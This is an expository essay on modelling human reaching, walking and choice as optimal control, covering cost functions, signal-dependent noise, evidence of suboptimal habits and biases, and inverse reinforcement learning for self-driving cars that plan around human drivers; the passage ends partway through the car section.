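# Modelling imperfect human behaviour as optimal control when the cost function is unknown

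## What does it mean to model a person as an optimal controller?

Optimal control is the branch of mathematics that works out how to steer a changing system at the lowest total cost. An engineer specifies how the system moves and what counts as a cost (fuel, time, distance from a target), then computes the best way to act. Researchers who study people use the same mathematics to predict what a person will do, by assuming that the person already acts in the best way. Much of the best evidence for this idea comes from reaching and pointing, where experimenters can measure behaviour precisely and set the task themselves.

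Movement also shows why such a model is useful. The human upper limb has more than 70 muscles and 34 rotational degrees of freedom (independent ways for the joints to turn), according to Mulla and Keir's *Neuromuscular control* (2023). Infinitely many patterns of muscle activity could bring a hand to the same cup, yet people reach for cups in much the same way each time. Minimising a cost function selects one of these patterns, and biomechanists have used optimisation for this purpose since the 1970s.

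### The parts of a control problem

The *state* is everything about the present that affects what happens next. For a reaching hand, that means position and velocity, and usually muscle force too. An *action* is what the person does in that state, such as a push or a turn of a steering wheel. The *dynamics* are the rule for how the state changes in response to an action, possibly with some randomness. A *cost function* gives each state and action a number, and the model assumes that the person keeps their total as low as possible.

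A *reward function* is a cost function with the sign reversed, so the person tries to make its total high. Movement scientists mostly use costs, while rewards are customary in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The choice makes no substantive difference. Reinforcement learning often adds a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of the same reward now.

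The person is assumed to have found a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for each state. Unlike a plan, which lists actions in advance, a policy covers whatever state turns up.

Finding the best policy is hard because an action that is cheap now may lead somewhere expensive. The standard remedy, as Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied sensorimotor control*, explain, is to work backwards from the end. Write v(s) for the lowest cost that anyone starting from state s can still achieve. Then

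v(s) = the minimum, over actions a, of [ c(s, a) + v(next state) ]

where c(s, a) is the immediate cost. This is the Bellman equation. Once v is known for every state that could come next, choosing well takes only a comparison of the actions available now.

### One push, three explanations

Suppose a person has to move a hand 10 cm to a target with a single push. A push of size u carries the hand u centimetres. Missing costs the square of the distance left over, and pushing costs a quarter of the square of the push:

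J(u) = (10 − u)² + 0.25u²

A push of 10 reaches the target and costs 0 + 25 = 25. A push of 8 leaves the hand 2 cm short but costs only 4 + 16 = 20. This is the minimum, because the slope of J, −2(10 − u) + 0.5u, is zero at u = 8. An observer measuring the distance to the target would record a 2 cm error, even though the push is optimal under the person's own cost function.

Now suppose that the person cares only about hitting the target, not about effort, but wrongly believes that each push carries the hand 1.25 times as far as it really does. This person minimises (10 − 1.25u)², which reaches zero at u = 8. The false belief therefore makes the hand stop in the same place as before.

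Chance could also put it there. A person with correct beliefs and no dislike of effort may aim for a push of 10 cm but have an unsteady hand. If pushes scatter around the intended size with a standard deviation of 2 cm, about one in six will fall short by 2 cm or more.

So a single action is compatible with a cost that the onlooker had not counted, with a false belief, and with bad luck. Telling the person that the hand fell short can help distinguish these explanations. Someone who minds effort should push the same amount again, and someone with a false belief should push harder. Someone who was unlucky will probably land nearer the target next time even without being told. Repetition exposes chance error, because the average push drifts towards 10. It does not separate effort from false belief, and neither does moving the target, because at any distance D the person who minds effort and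 the person with the wrong belief both push D/1.25. Doubling the cost of effort, for instance, would separate them, because it would lower the first person's push to about 6.7 and leave the second person's at 8.

Extending the example to two pushes shows why the solution is a policy, which sets each push according to the distance left, rather than a fixed plan. Each push has the same effort cost as before, and the miss counts only at the end. With d centimetres to go and one push left, the best push is 0.8d, and the remaining cost is 0.2d². The best first push u therefore minimises its effort cost plus the remaining cost from where it leaves the hand, 0.25u² + 0.2(10 − u)², which gives u ≈ 4.4. If the hand moves as expected, the second push is also 4.4 and the hand ends 1.1 cm short. But if a slip carries the hand 6 cm on the first push, the policy gives a second push of only 3.2, at a remaining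 cost of 3.2. A fixed plan would still use a push of 4.4, at a remaining cost of about 5.1.

The discussion so far goes from cost to behaviour, which is the *forward problem*. The *inverse problem* goes from behaviour to cost. An observer sees the hand stop at 8 cm and asks what the person was minimising. Movement researchers call this inverse optimal control, and researchers in other fields call it inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose the observer assumes a cost of the form (10 − u)² + ru², correct beliefs and a steady hand. The best push is then 10/(1 + r), so a push of 8 means r = 0.25. But the observer would also infer r = 0.25 for the person with the false belief, whose cost puts no weight on effort. The accuracy of the inferred cost therefore depends on the *human model*, the assumed link between what people want and what they do.

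Most research on movement has avoided the inverse problem. *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics* (Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf, 2021) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers hypothesise a cost function, compute the optimal movements and compare them with recorded ones. The field has progressed largely through better guesses about the cost function.

### Smoothness, accuracy and feedback

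An influential early guess was smoothness. Flash and Hogan (1985), in *The coordination of arm movements*, scored every possible movement of the hand with a measure of performance and used optimisation theory to find the trajectory with the best score. Their measure is jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, squared and summed over the whole movement. In the notation of *Invariant properties of upper limb movement trajectory control*, the path with the least jerk from x₀ to x₁ is

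x = x₀ + (x₁ − x₀)(10τ³ − 15τ⁴ + 6τ⁵)

where τ runs from 0 at the start of the movement to 1 at the end. On a 10 cm reach that takes half a second, the hand covers only about 1 cm in the first quarter of the time. It passes the midpoint at 37.5 cm per second, nearly twice its average speed, and slows down as gradually as it sped up. Real reaches show this bell-shaped speed curve, and Flash and Hogan found that the model matched arm movements in a plane in quantitative detail.

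The minimum-jerk model requires the modeller to fix the end point and duration in advance, so the hand always arrives and the model cannot produce the 2 cm shortfall. The model also has no noise, so it cannot explain why one reach differs from the next. It is also unclear why a nervous system would minimise jerk.

In 1998 Christopher Harris and Daniel Wolpert proposed a model in which movements are smooth because smoothness makes them more accurate. Their minimum-variance model minimises the variance of the hand's or eye's final position. Its one physiological assumption is *signal-dependent noise*, meaning that the stronger the command to a muscle, the more that command varies. This favours gentle movement. Suppose the standard deviation of a push is a tenth of its size. One push of 10 cm then has a standard deviation of 1 cm. Two pushes of 5 cm have standard deviations of 0.5 cm each, and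 because their variances add, the hand's final position has a standard deviation of only 0.7 cm. Abrupt changes of speed need strong commands, so for a given duration the most accurate movement is smooth.

The model uses this to derive the bell-shaped speed curve of the arm and the speed curves of rapid eye movements. It also predicts the slowing of the hand around tight curves, and Fitts's law, by which movement time grows with the logarithm of the ratio of distance to target width. Its cost is more plausible than jerk, because people have an obvious reason to care where the hand ends up and can see when it misses. But the model still fixes the entire sequence of commands before the movement begins, so it omits the corrections that people plainly make along the way.

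Optimal feedback control includes the corrections made during a movement. *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (Todorov and Jordan, 2002) replaced the sequence of commands with a policy that turns the latest estimate of the body's state into the next command. The cost consists of task error and effort. If the task is to pass through one point and stop at another, the task error includes the distance from each point at the required time and any failure to stop at the end, but the cost does not specify a path between the points.

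That omission has a testable consequence. The same year, Todorov and Jordan proved in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement* that, for a broad class of problems, the optimal policy corrects a deviation only when it interferes with the task. Correcting a harmless deviation gains nothing, takes effort and adds signal-dependent noise. Variability should therefore accumulate wherever the task permits it. In one of their simulations, two points start 20 cm apart and have to stop at the same place, but the task doesn't specify where. They always stop close together, but the meeting place varies from trial to trial.

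People show the same pattern. In one experiment, eight people either moved the hand through a series of six targets or traced a smooth curve. Todorov and Jordan measured how much the variance of the paths changed along the way, as the difference between its largest and smallest values divided by its mean. This index was 2.10 with separate targets and 1.43 with the curve, so people let the hand's path vary more between targets when only the targets mattered. Todorov and Jordan also tested whether people could be tracking a planned path that differs between conditions. For another experiment, which compared 5 targets with 21, they built controllers that tracked each condition's average path. These controllers were more variable overall in the faster condition, but they did not reproduce the rise in variability between targets.

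### The linear-quadratic-Gaussian model

Most of these calculations use one mathematical form, the linear-quadratic-Gaussian model, because it is among the few problems with noise and feedback that anyone can solve efficiently. Its ingredients are

next state = A × state + B × action + noise

observation = H × state + noise

cost = expected sum of (stateᵀ Q state + actionᵀ R action)

A, B, H, Q and R are matrices, or single numbers in the simplest cases. *Linear* refers to the dynamics, *quadratic* to the squared costs and *Gaussian* to the bell-curve noise. Q sets the penalty for being in the wrong state, and R sets the penalty for effort. The push example is a simple case of this model without the noise.

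The solution has two parts. A Kalman filter estimates the state. It predicts the hand's position from the last estimate and the last command, then adjusts the prediction towards the sensed position by an amount that depends on how reliable the senses are. A controller then multiplies that estimate by a set of gains to get the next command, much as the rule "push 0.8d" did above. In the standard model, an engineer can design the two parts separately. Noise of a fixed size makes every option worse by the same amount, so it does not change which option is best. If the hand's landing point had a variance of 4 whatever the push, the average cost of every push would rise by 4, and 8 would still be the best push.

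This no longer holds when the noise is signal-dependent. If effort carries no penalty in the push example and the standard deviation of each push is half its size, the expected squared miss is (10 − u)² from the average error plus (0.5u)² from the scatter. This equals the original formula, (10 − u)² + 0.25u², so a person who cares only about accuracy now aims 2 cm short. The same thing happens in the full model, where Todorov and Jordan's formula for the controller's gains adds a noise term to the effort weight R. A dislike of effort and a noisy muscle can therefore produce the same average movement, although the scatter around that average would help to tell them apart.

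The second complication is that when commands create noise, the filter and the controller can no longer be computed separately, as Schultheis and colleagues note. The best filter depends on which commands the controller will issue, and the best controller depends on how well the filter tracks the state. The available solution is approximate. The modeller improves the controller with the filter held fixed, then improves the filter with the controller held fixed, and repeats. In Todorov and Jordan's numerical tests, this procedure always reached the same answer, wherever it started.

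Todorov lists three ways in which the standard model is unrealistic: the body's dynamics are not linear, the costs that matter to people are probably not quadratic everywhere, and motor noise varies with the control signal. He regards the last as especially serious, because smooth trajectories, the trade-off between speed and accuracy, and the structure of movement variability all seem to depend on signal-dependent noise.

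The effort weight is less well justified. If it is too large, the optimal policy is not to move at all. Todorov and Jordan picked a value low enough to avoid unrealistic shortfalls and high enough to have some effect. This is sensible for a simulation, but it means they chose the cost function partly from the data.

Some shortfalls are real, however. In *Evidence for the Flexible Sensorimotor Strategies Predicted by Optimal Feedback Control* (2007), Liu and Todorov had seven people make 30 cm reaches to a target that sometimes jumped 5 cm to one side after 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds. When the target jumped at 300 milliseconds, the hand stopped clearly short of the new position. There was enough time for a full correction, since the late correction lasted about 400 milliseconds and an accurate 5 cm movement takes a little under 300. Minimum-jerk models predict a full correction. An optimal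 feedback model that penalises missing the target, failing to come to rest and using energy reproduces the shortfall, partly because a hand that is settling to a stop responds less to a late change of target.

Liu and Todorov could not measure the energy weight independently and adjusted it to fit the data, so the match with the first experiment is modest evidence. Their follow-up experiments provide stronger evidence. If the need to stop causes part of the shortfall, people should be more accurate when they are free to hit the target hard. People were indeed more accurate when a robot held the target and could absorb the blow.

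### Two hands and one cursor

*Optimal Task-Dependent Changes of Bimanual Feedback Control and Adaptation* (Diedrichsen, 2007) reports what is probably the clearest success of the approach. Ten right-handed people reached 10 cm with both hands at once, each hand holding a robotic device. In the two-cursor condition, each hand moved its own cursor to its own target. In the one-cursor condition, the hands made much the same movements, but the screen showed a single cursor at the average position of the two hands, and participants had to move it to a single target. On a random half of the trials, the robot pushed one hand sideways with a force that grew with the hand's forward speed.

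The model's cost for two cursors sums each hand's squared distance from its own target, any speed left at the end, and the squared motor commands. Diedrichsen set the weights to match the speed of undisturbed movements, and the arm's stiffness to match the disturbed hand in the two-cursor condition. The one-cursor model differed only in its distance term, which was the squared distance between the average position of the two hands and the single target.

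That one change alters the best response to a push. With a shared cursor, the undisturbed hand can help correct the error, which it cannot do when each hand has its own cursor. Suppose the push knocks the shared cursor 1 cm off course. One hand could cancel the error alone by moving 2 cm, for a squared effort of 4, or both hands could move 1 cm each, for a total squared effort of 2. The model therefore predicts that both hands will correct.

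People behaved as predicted. The undisturbed hand showed no significant change with two cursors, but with one cursor it began to correct 190 milliseconds after the start of the movement. The disturbed hand also corrected less than it had with two cursors, and the way the hands divided the correction matched the model quantitatively. Seeing the shared cursor drift off course might have triggered the reaction, so Diedrichsen hid the cursor during half the trials in the later blocks. The two conditions then differed only in what people believed they were controlling, and both hands still corrected in the one-cursor condition.

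Undisturbed movements gave a further test. If people correct only errors that matter to the task, then in the one-cursor condition, when one hand drifts left, the other should tend to drift right, because the two drifts cancel out in the cursor's position. The correlation between the hands' end points was −0.81 with one cursor and −0.22 with two. With the cursor hidden, it was −0.44 and −0.18. Todorov and Jordan had found the same pattern in a second simulation, where two points had to stop with their midpoint at a set place. The end points varied most in the direction that left the midpoint unchanged, with one point going further left as the other went further right.

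The task also changed what people learned. With two cursors, a disturbed hand adjusted its next movement by about 12 per cent of the error, and little of this adjustment passed to the other hand. With one cursor, the other hand adjusted significantly more and the disturbed hand significantly less. Eight new participants then practised for 80 movements against a force that always pushed one hand the same way. In the one-cursor condition, the hand that felt no force also learned to compensate for it. The control model alone does not predict these learning rates. Diedrichsen suggests that a hand learns how to start each movement from the correction it made on the previous trial, and in the one-cursor data, the hands that corrected more did adapt more.

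The experiment is persuasive because so little of the model could be adjusted. Diedrichsen set the weights using one kind of movement, then changed a single term to match the new task, and the model produced the new behaviour. The qualitative predictions hold across a wide range of parameter values. But the study was small and tested a simple skill, and people may well settle for policies that are merely good enough in harder ones. Diedrichsen also did not have to guess the distance term, having told the participants where to put the cursor and rewarded them for getting within 5 mm in less than 700 milliseconds. Nobody gives such instructions outside the laboratory, and one of the field's remaining challenges, according to Almani and colleagues, is to find one cost function that explains a large repertoire of movements.

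## How far do people's actions fall short of the optimum?

Diedrichsen's participants shared corrections between their hands much as the best policy would. In other tasks with equally clear goals, people have wasted effort for an hour or more, or made contradictory choices between gambles. Such shortfalls have several possible causes, including a mistake by the observer rather than the person, and these causes call for different remedies.

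| Cause | What happens | What should reduce the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The hand slips, or the person picks a worse option by chance | Averaging over many repetitions |
| Habit | The person repeats a familiar action after conditions have changed | Leading the person into a new routine |
| False belief about the dynamics | The person acts well for a world that works differently | Accurate feedback on what each action does |
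| Limited planning | The person looks only a few steps ahead, or considers few options | A simpler problem or more time |
| Inconsistent preferences over time | The person plans one thing and wants another when the moment comes | A binding commitment made in advance |
| Incomplete learning | The person has not yet found the better action | Practice that includes the better action |
| Omitted cost | The person minimises something that the observer left out | Adding the missing term to the observer's cost function |

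These causes overlap. For example, a habit may survive because learning is incomplete. As the 10 cm push showed, a single action rarely reveals which cause is at work. Decision noise affects the choice itself, whereas motor noise enters after the decision, so it is part of the dynamics and a person can plan for it.

### Aiming with an unsteady hand

People plan for their own motor noise very well. Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy tested this in *Statistical decision theory and the selection of rapid, goal-directed movements* (2003). Participants earned money by quickly touching a green region on a screen and lost money if their finger landed in a nearby red region.

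A simplified version shows what the best aim involves. Suppose the target is a vertical strip 18 mm wide that pays 100 points. Landing anywhere to its left costs 500 points, landing to its right costs nothing, and touches scatter around the aim point with a standard deviation of 6 mm. Someone who aims at the middle of the strip earns 53 points on average. The best aim lies to the right of the middle by

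shift = (σ²/w) × ln(1 + L/G)

where σ is the standard deviation, w the width of the strip, L the penalty and G the gain. Here the shift is 3.6 mm, and it raises the average to 71 points, although the finger now hits the target on 80 per cent of touches instead of 87. A person with half the scatter should shift only a quarter as far. Aiming well therefore takes some knowledge of one's own unsteadiness.

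Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy varied the size of the penalty, the number of red regions and their overlap with the target. Participants' behaviour stayed close to the predictions of a model that maximises expected winnings. Dean, Wu and Maloney (2007) found a similar result for timing in *Trading off speed and accuracy in rapid, goal-directed movements*. They made the value of a target fall steadily to zero, so waiting reduced the possible winnings and rushing reduced accuracy. They could not distinguish the performance of 13 of their 16 participants from the optimum.

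These results are impressive, but a person can win nearly the maximum with a plan that is noticeably off. In the strip example, someone who misjudges the best aim by 1 mm in either direction loses only about 1 point of the 71.

### Habits in muscles and walking

People aim with muscles they have used all their lives. De Rugy, Loeb and Carroll, in *Muscle Coordination Is Habitual Rather than Optimal* (2012), tested what people do when those muscles change. Participants moved a cursor to 16 targets by pushing with the wrist against a fixed device. A computer then moved the cursor using the electrical activity of five wrist muscles instead of the measured force, so the experimenters could change any muscle's apparent effect.

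For six people, the experimenters removed one muscle's effect on the task. A controller that penalises effort should stop activating that muscle. Its activity instead rose to 2.87 times the earlier level and showed no reduction after 768 attempts, or about an hour and a half. The participants learned to hit the targets by pushing harder and in a different direction, using their usual muscle pattern for that push. When the experimenters instead made one muscle unusually noisy, people used it as much as before, although the minimum-variance idea suggests they should use it less.

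People may have fallen short because the screen and the wrist gave conflicting information. De Rugy and colleagues therefore weakened a real muscle by stretching it while electrical pulses made it contract. An effort-minimising model predicted that people would use the damaged muscle 1.17 times as much as before, but they used it 1.80 times as much. The nervous system might also be unable to produce the required muscle patterns, so the experimenters tested one that people produce whenever they turn their palm up. They gave a palm-down wrist the simulated mechanics of a palm-up one, and all five participants stayed closer to the palm-down pattern.

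The groups were small, and two hours is short compared with a lifetime of practice. De Rugy and colleagues reply that the same two hours were enough for people to relearn the task itself. By contrast, Izawa and colleagues (2008) found that people who practise reaching in a new environment not only cancel the disturbance but also search for a better movement plan, in a process that resembles re-optimisation. The two findings may be compatible, because a person could re-optimise the path of the hand while still dividing the work between muscles out of habit.

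De Rugy's participants may never have tried the lower-effort pattern. Ganesh, Haruno and colleagues (2010), in *Motor Memory and Local Minimization of Error and Effort, Not Global Optimization*, made sure that their participants tried the lower-effort option. A robot shook each person's wrist, and the person had to keep the shaking within 3 degrees. The participants did not know that the robot set the size of the shaking according to how hard they tensed two opposing wrist muscles. Tensing hard and staying fairly relaxed both worked, but anything in between let the wrist swing too far. In the first version of the task, the relaxed strategy saved about 40 per cent of a maximal contraction.

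Five people began with three free trials. In the next three, a display made them start with the other strategy, and then they did three more free trials. After that, the experimenters forced them back to their original strategy before letting them choose freely again. Each time, all five kept using the strategy they had just been forced to use, even if that meant tensing hard soon after succeeding while relaxed. Ten people did a second version, in which the two strategies grew more alike as each trial went on, and they also repeated what they had done in the forced trials. Some even copied a mid-trial jump from one strategy to the other, although it briefly worsened their performance. Most of the ten said they had no strategy beyond keeping the wrist within the target.

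Effort did matter within each strategy. In the second version, participants relaxed by about 0.25 per cent of their maximum per second, twice the rate that would have kept the shaking constant. So they accepted a little more shaking in return for less effort, but did not switch to the strategy that would have saved far more effort. Ganesh and colleagues call this local optimisation.

Walkers can get closer to the optimum if they are given some help. Selinger, O'Connor and colleagues (2015), in *Humans Can Continuously Optimize Energetic Cost during Walking*, fitted people with robotic braces that resisted the movement of the knees. In one setting, the resistance grew as the person took more steps per minute, so slower stepping used the least energy. In the other, quicker stepping used the least. For the first 12 minutes, nobody's stepping rate shifted reliably in either setting, perhaps because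 rates naturally varied by only about 1 per cent, too little to reveal that a different rate would use less energy.

The walkers spent 15 minutes trying faster and slower steps, partly in time with a metronome. They then chose to step 5.7 per cent more slowly in the first setting and 6.9 per cent faster in the second. Measurements of their breathing showed that walking at these rates used 8.1 and 4.0 per cent less energy than walking at their original ones. The new rates did not minimise the resistance at the knee, so energy is a more convincing explanation than comfort, although Selinger and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out every alternative. When the braces stopped resisting, people kept the new rate for minutes, although it now used more energy than necessary.

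*Is natural variability in gait sufficient to initiate spontaneous energy optimization* (Wong, Selinger and Donelan, 2019) likewise reports that treadmill walkers do not usually find the gait that uses less energy unprompted, and need to experience how energy use has changed. The difference from the wrist task may arise because energy use in walking falls smoothly towards a single best rate, so a person who has felt energy use fall can improve in small steps. In the wrist task, every route to the lower-cost strategy passes through a range in which the person fails.

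### Choices about chance and time

People depart systematically from optimality when they choose between gambles, where motor habits play no part. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, and 80 per cent took the certain sum. When they divided both probabilities by four, offering a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 or a 20 per cent chance of 4,000, 65 per cent preferred the chance of 4,000.

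No way of valuing money makes both majority choices optimal. If u(x) is the value of a sum x, with u(0) = 0, the first choice implies u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). The second implies 0.25 × u(3,000) < 0.2 × u(4,000). Dividing by 0.25 gives u(3,000) < 0.8 × u(4,000), which contradicts the first inequality.

One explanation is that people misjudge probabilities or give them the wrong weight. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman used choices between gambles to estimate that the typical participant treated a 1 per cent chance of a gain as if it were between 5 and 6 per cent, and a 99 per cent chance as if it were about 91 per cent. Participants also showed *loss aversion*, weighting a loss a little more than twice as heavily as an equal gain. In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 questions with about 4,000 people in 19 countries and reproduced most of the original results,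 though often in weaker form.

It is less clear whether loss aversion is a mistake. If losing £10 really hurts more than winning £10 pleases, the extra pain belongs in the person's cost function. This argument is weaker when the wording alone determines what counts as a loss. In a problem Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, 72 per cent of respondents chose a programme that would certainly save 200 of 600 people. Only 22 per cent of a second group chose the same programme when told that 400 people would die under it.

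Preferences also shift with time. If a person's discount factor is constant, postponing two rewards by the same number of days multiplies both values by the same amount, so it cannot change which one the person prefers. But in *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward* (1995), Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein found that 34 of 36 participants switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one as both drew nearer. An observer who sees only one choice by such a person cannot tell which reward the person "really" wants.

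These results seem hard to reconcile with people's near-optimal aiming in tasks that are also gambles for money. *Decision Making, Movement Planning, and Statistical Decision Theory* (Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy, 2008) compares the two kinds of task in the same mathematical terms and notes that people often misrepresent probabilities in the economic ones. An obvious difference is that people pointing at a screen have experienced the scatter of their own movements many times, while people reading about a lottery have only a stated probability.

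But people can misjudge chance in movement tasks too. In 2009 Shih-Wei Wu, Mauricio Delgado and Laurence Maloney turned gambles like Kahneman and Tversky's into pointing tasks with equivalent odds. Participants distorted the odds in both versions, giving small probabilities too much weight in the lotteries and too little in the pointing task. Good aiming in one layout is therefore weak evidence that a person handles risk well in general.

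### Behaviour that only looks wasteful

Some apparent waste disappears when the model becomes more realistic. People often tense the muscles on both sides of a joint at once, which is called *co-contraction*. The muscles pull against each other, so the effort produces no movement. Mulla and Keir report that models based on effort systematically underestimate co-contraction, even in the most advanced simulations of the body.

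Koelewijn and Van Den Bogert (2022), in *Antagonistic co-contraction can minimize muscular effort in systems with uncertainty*, showed how co-contraction could save effort. They simulated an upright pendulum with a muscle on each side and struck it with a random turning force every tenth of a second. The control signal to each muscle was

u = u₀ ± (K_P × angle + K_D × angular velocity)

where u₀ is a constant level of tension in both muscles, and the bracketed part is a correction that pulls the pendulum back upright. The computer searched for the values of u₀, K_P and K_D that used the least effort, defined as the average squared muscle signal, while the pendulum's typical deviation stayed within 5 degrees.

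When corrections took effect after a delay of 10 milliseconds, the best controller kept both muscles tense. Its effort score was 0.0957, about 20 per cent lower than the 0.120 of the best controller without deliberate co-contraction. A tense muscle is stiff and resists a disturbance at once, so it needs fewer large corrections later. Without a delay, the best controller for the same task used no extra tension. With a delay of 15 milliseconds or more, the controller that relied on corrections alone could not meet the 5-degree limit.

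The simulation shows that co-contraction can be efficient, which the standard linear-quadratic-Gaussian model would not have predicted because muscles in that model do not stiffen when they tense. Koelewijn and Van Den Bogert invented the task and did not compare their results with human data, so the simulation does not show that people tense their muscles by the right amount. Nor does it show that co-contraction was efficient for people in the wrist-shaking task, where staying relaxed controlled the shaking about as well as tensing hard.

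Making a task harder can also reveal a missing cost. In *The reserve of joint torque determines movement coordination*, Faity, Mottet and colleagues (2021) asked 26 seated people to reach for a ball at arm's length. Moving the heavy trunk seems inefficient, and people hardly did so with an empty hand, when the trunk contributed 11 per cent of the reach. When they held a dumbbell that brought the shoulder's load to 75 per cent of its maximum, the trunk's share rose to 27.5 per cent. All of them could use the trunk less when asked, but the turning force at the shoulder then rose from about 60 to 74 per cent of its maximum. They seem to have been keeping some of the shoulder's strength in reserve, and a model of hand movement alone would omit the cost of using up that reserve. Faity and colleagues did not compute the optimal posture, so we don't know how close people came to it.

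The proposed objective can change from one attempt to the next. In *Success-efficient/failure-safe strategy for hierarchical reinforcement motor learning*, Babič, Kunavar and colleagues (2025) had 20 people stand up from a squat while a machine pulled them backwards. On average, participants had to step back to avoid falling about 24 times before they completed 60 successful attempts. They leaned further against the pull after a failure, and their path became slightly straighter, and so more efficient, between consecutive successes. Babič and colleagues conclude that people pursue safety in response to failure and efficiency in response to success. But only the change after failures was statistically significant, and people would also lean further after nearly falling if they were simply correcting an error.

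### The cost of thinking

Thinking takes time and effort too. *Resource rationality* is the view that people make the best use of limited mental resources. In *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out a method based on it. Instead of asking which action is best, the modeller asks which way of deciding is best, once its costs count:

value of a procedure = expected reward from the resulting action − expected cost of the thinking

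Suppose one option is worth 10 and the other nothing, and each time a person considers them, their impression favours the better one with probability 0.7. Acting on a single impression gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time, while following the majority of three gives it 78 per cent of the time. If each impression takes time and effort worth 0.5, the expected net value is 7 − 0.5 = 6.5 for one impression and 7.84 − 1.5 = 6.34 for three. The best procedure is then to act on the first impression and be wrong 30 per cent of the time. If that time and effort is worth only 0.1, the best number of impressions rises to eleven and the error rate drops to 8 per cent.

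On this account, people should make fewer mistakes when mistakes carry a larger penalty or thinking carries a smaller one. In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2018), Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues tested this prediction on *anchoring*, the tendency for estimates to stay too close to an initial guess. They varied the penalties for time and error separately. People moved further from the starting guess when the penalty for error was higher, and less far when the penalty for time was higher. This supports the theory better than a fit to existing biases would, because the experimenters set the penalties themselves.

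Outside such experiments, nobody can directly measure the burden of thinking for longer, so a modeller can often assume a value that makes a given mistake look sensible. There is also a regress, because finding the best way to decide is itself a hard problem that the person has to solve with the same limited resources. Lieder and Griffiths can answer that evolution and experience solve much of this problem in advance, but then we should expect people to reason well mainly in the situations that shaped them.

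### Can anything refute optimality?

Any behaviour is optimal under some cost function. For example, if the cost is 0 for doing whatever the person did in each state and 1 for doing anything else, the person's behaviour is optimal by construction, and the model explains nothing about it.

Real proposals are subtler, but they can have a similar problem. Participants in the wrist-shaking task sometimes tensed and sometimes relaxed under identical conditions, depending on what they had just practised. If a cost on tension and shaking made one strategy strictly better, it could not produce both choices. Adding a cost for departing from the last successful muscle pattern would make both optimal. This added cost may explain the behaviour if it reflects something measurable, such as the risk of failing on the way to the other strategy, but it merely redescribes habit if the only evidence for it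 is that people repeat themselves.

De Rugy and colleagues state that researchers who infer a cost from a set of data cannot use the same data to test whether the behaviour is optimal. They created a new test by altering the muscles, and believe the result counts against optimality whatever the cost function. That claim is slightly too strong, because a large enough cost of changing one's muscle pattern would also fit their data. But the result is strong evidence against effort and variability, the costs that movement scientists have usually proposed.

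An added cost is justified when it predicts something that the modeller did not use to choose it. Diedrichsen's model did this when he changed one term to match a new task. So did the energy account of walking, when Selinger and colleagues moved the optimum in two directions and walkers followed it both times. It also helps to say in advance which costs are allowed. People's choices between Kahneman and Tversky's pair of gambles refute every theory in which people maximise the average value of the money they end up with, however they value money. A theorist can still explain those choices by adding a cost for the disappointment of missing a near-certain prize, but that is a new claim and needs its own evidence.

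Gerald Loeb, a co-author of the altered-muscle study, rejects the framework more thoroughly in *Optimal isn't good enough* (2012). He argues that people find movements by trial and error, store those that work well enough and recall them later, and that the nervous system does not compute optimal solutions. According to Faity and colleagues, he also objects that a cost function makes no biological sense unless it is based on something the person can feel.

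Optimal control is meant to predict behaviour, whatever process produces it. It can do this for familiar tasks, because long practice can bring good-enough habits close to the optimum. *Are muscle synergies useful for neural control?* (de Rugy, Loeb and Carroll, 2013) separately broke down recorded muscle patterns and computed effort-minimising ones into a few fixed combinations of muscles, and found similar results. The process matters when conditions change, because a person who recalls old solutions will then act differently from one who computes new ones.

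The claim that people settle for a "good enough" solution is also hard to refute, because it permits almost any behaviour that gets the task done. It becomes testable when it specifies which solution a person will use. Ganesh and colleagues' results suggest that people repeat the last solution that worked and reduce its effort in small steps. If so, an observer needs to know a person's recent history as well as their cost function to predict what they will do. This rule would be wrong if people who had been made to tense their muscles went back to relaxing them without being prompted.

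## Why can a person's cost function not be taken as known?

A movement scientist who guesses the wrong cost function gets a poor fit and can try again. The mistake is more serious when a machine uses the cost function to decide how to act around people. A self-driving car, for example, may act on a wrong prediction that another driver will brake.

### Cars that plan around drivers

A cautious self-driving car predicts where other vehicles are going and keeps out of their way. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, notes that such a car may never merge onto a highway and can get stuck at a four-way stop. Human drivers merge because they expect others to make room.

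Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, gave a car a similar expectation. They modelled the other driver as an optimal planner with a reward function of their own. Write C for the car's plan over the next few moments and D for the driver's. In the model, the driver treats the car's plan as fixed and chooses the best response to it:

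D*(C) = the D that maximises the driver's reward, given C

The car's software then looks for the plan that scores best once the driver has responded:

C* = the C that maximises the car's reward, given C and D*(C)

The car carries out the first step of this plan, observes what happens and plans again.

This is a deliberate simplification, because real drivers also try to influence each other. Dragan gives three reasons for not modelling the encounter as a full game, in which each side anticipates the other. The calculation would take too long. A game between players with different aims usually has many solutions, and the car could not determine which one the person had in mind. People also probably do not make everyday decisions by solving games.

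Sadigh and colleagues modelled the driver's reward as a weighted sum of features and learned the weights in advance by inverse reinforcement learning. At that stage they allowed for error by assuming that drivers are "noisily optimal", so that a sequence of actions is more probable the more reward it earns. But when the car planned its own moves, it treated the learned weights as known and the driver as making no mistakes.

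The car behaved in ways that nobody had programmed. It merged in front of a person to make them slow down, and blocked two lanes to get them to move into a third. At an intersection, it backed up slightly so the person would go first. People in a driving simulator responded broadly as intended, and according to Dragan the car earned significantly more reward than when it treated them as obstacles. However, this reward measures the car's success and doesn't show what the other drivers thought of the encounter.

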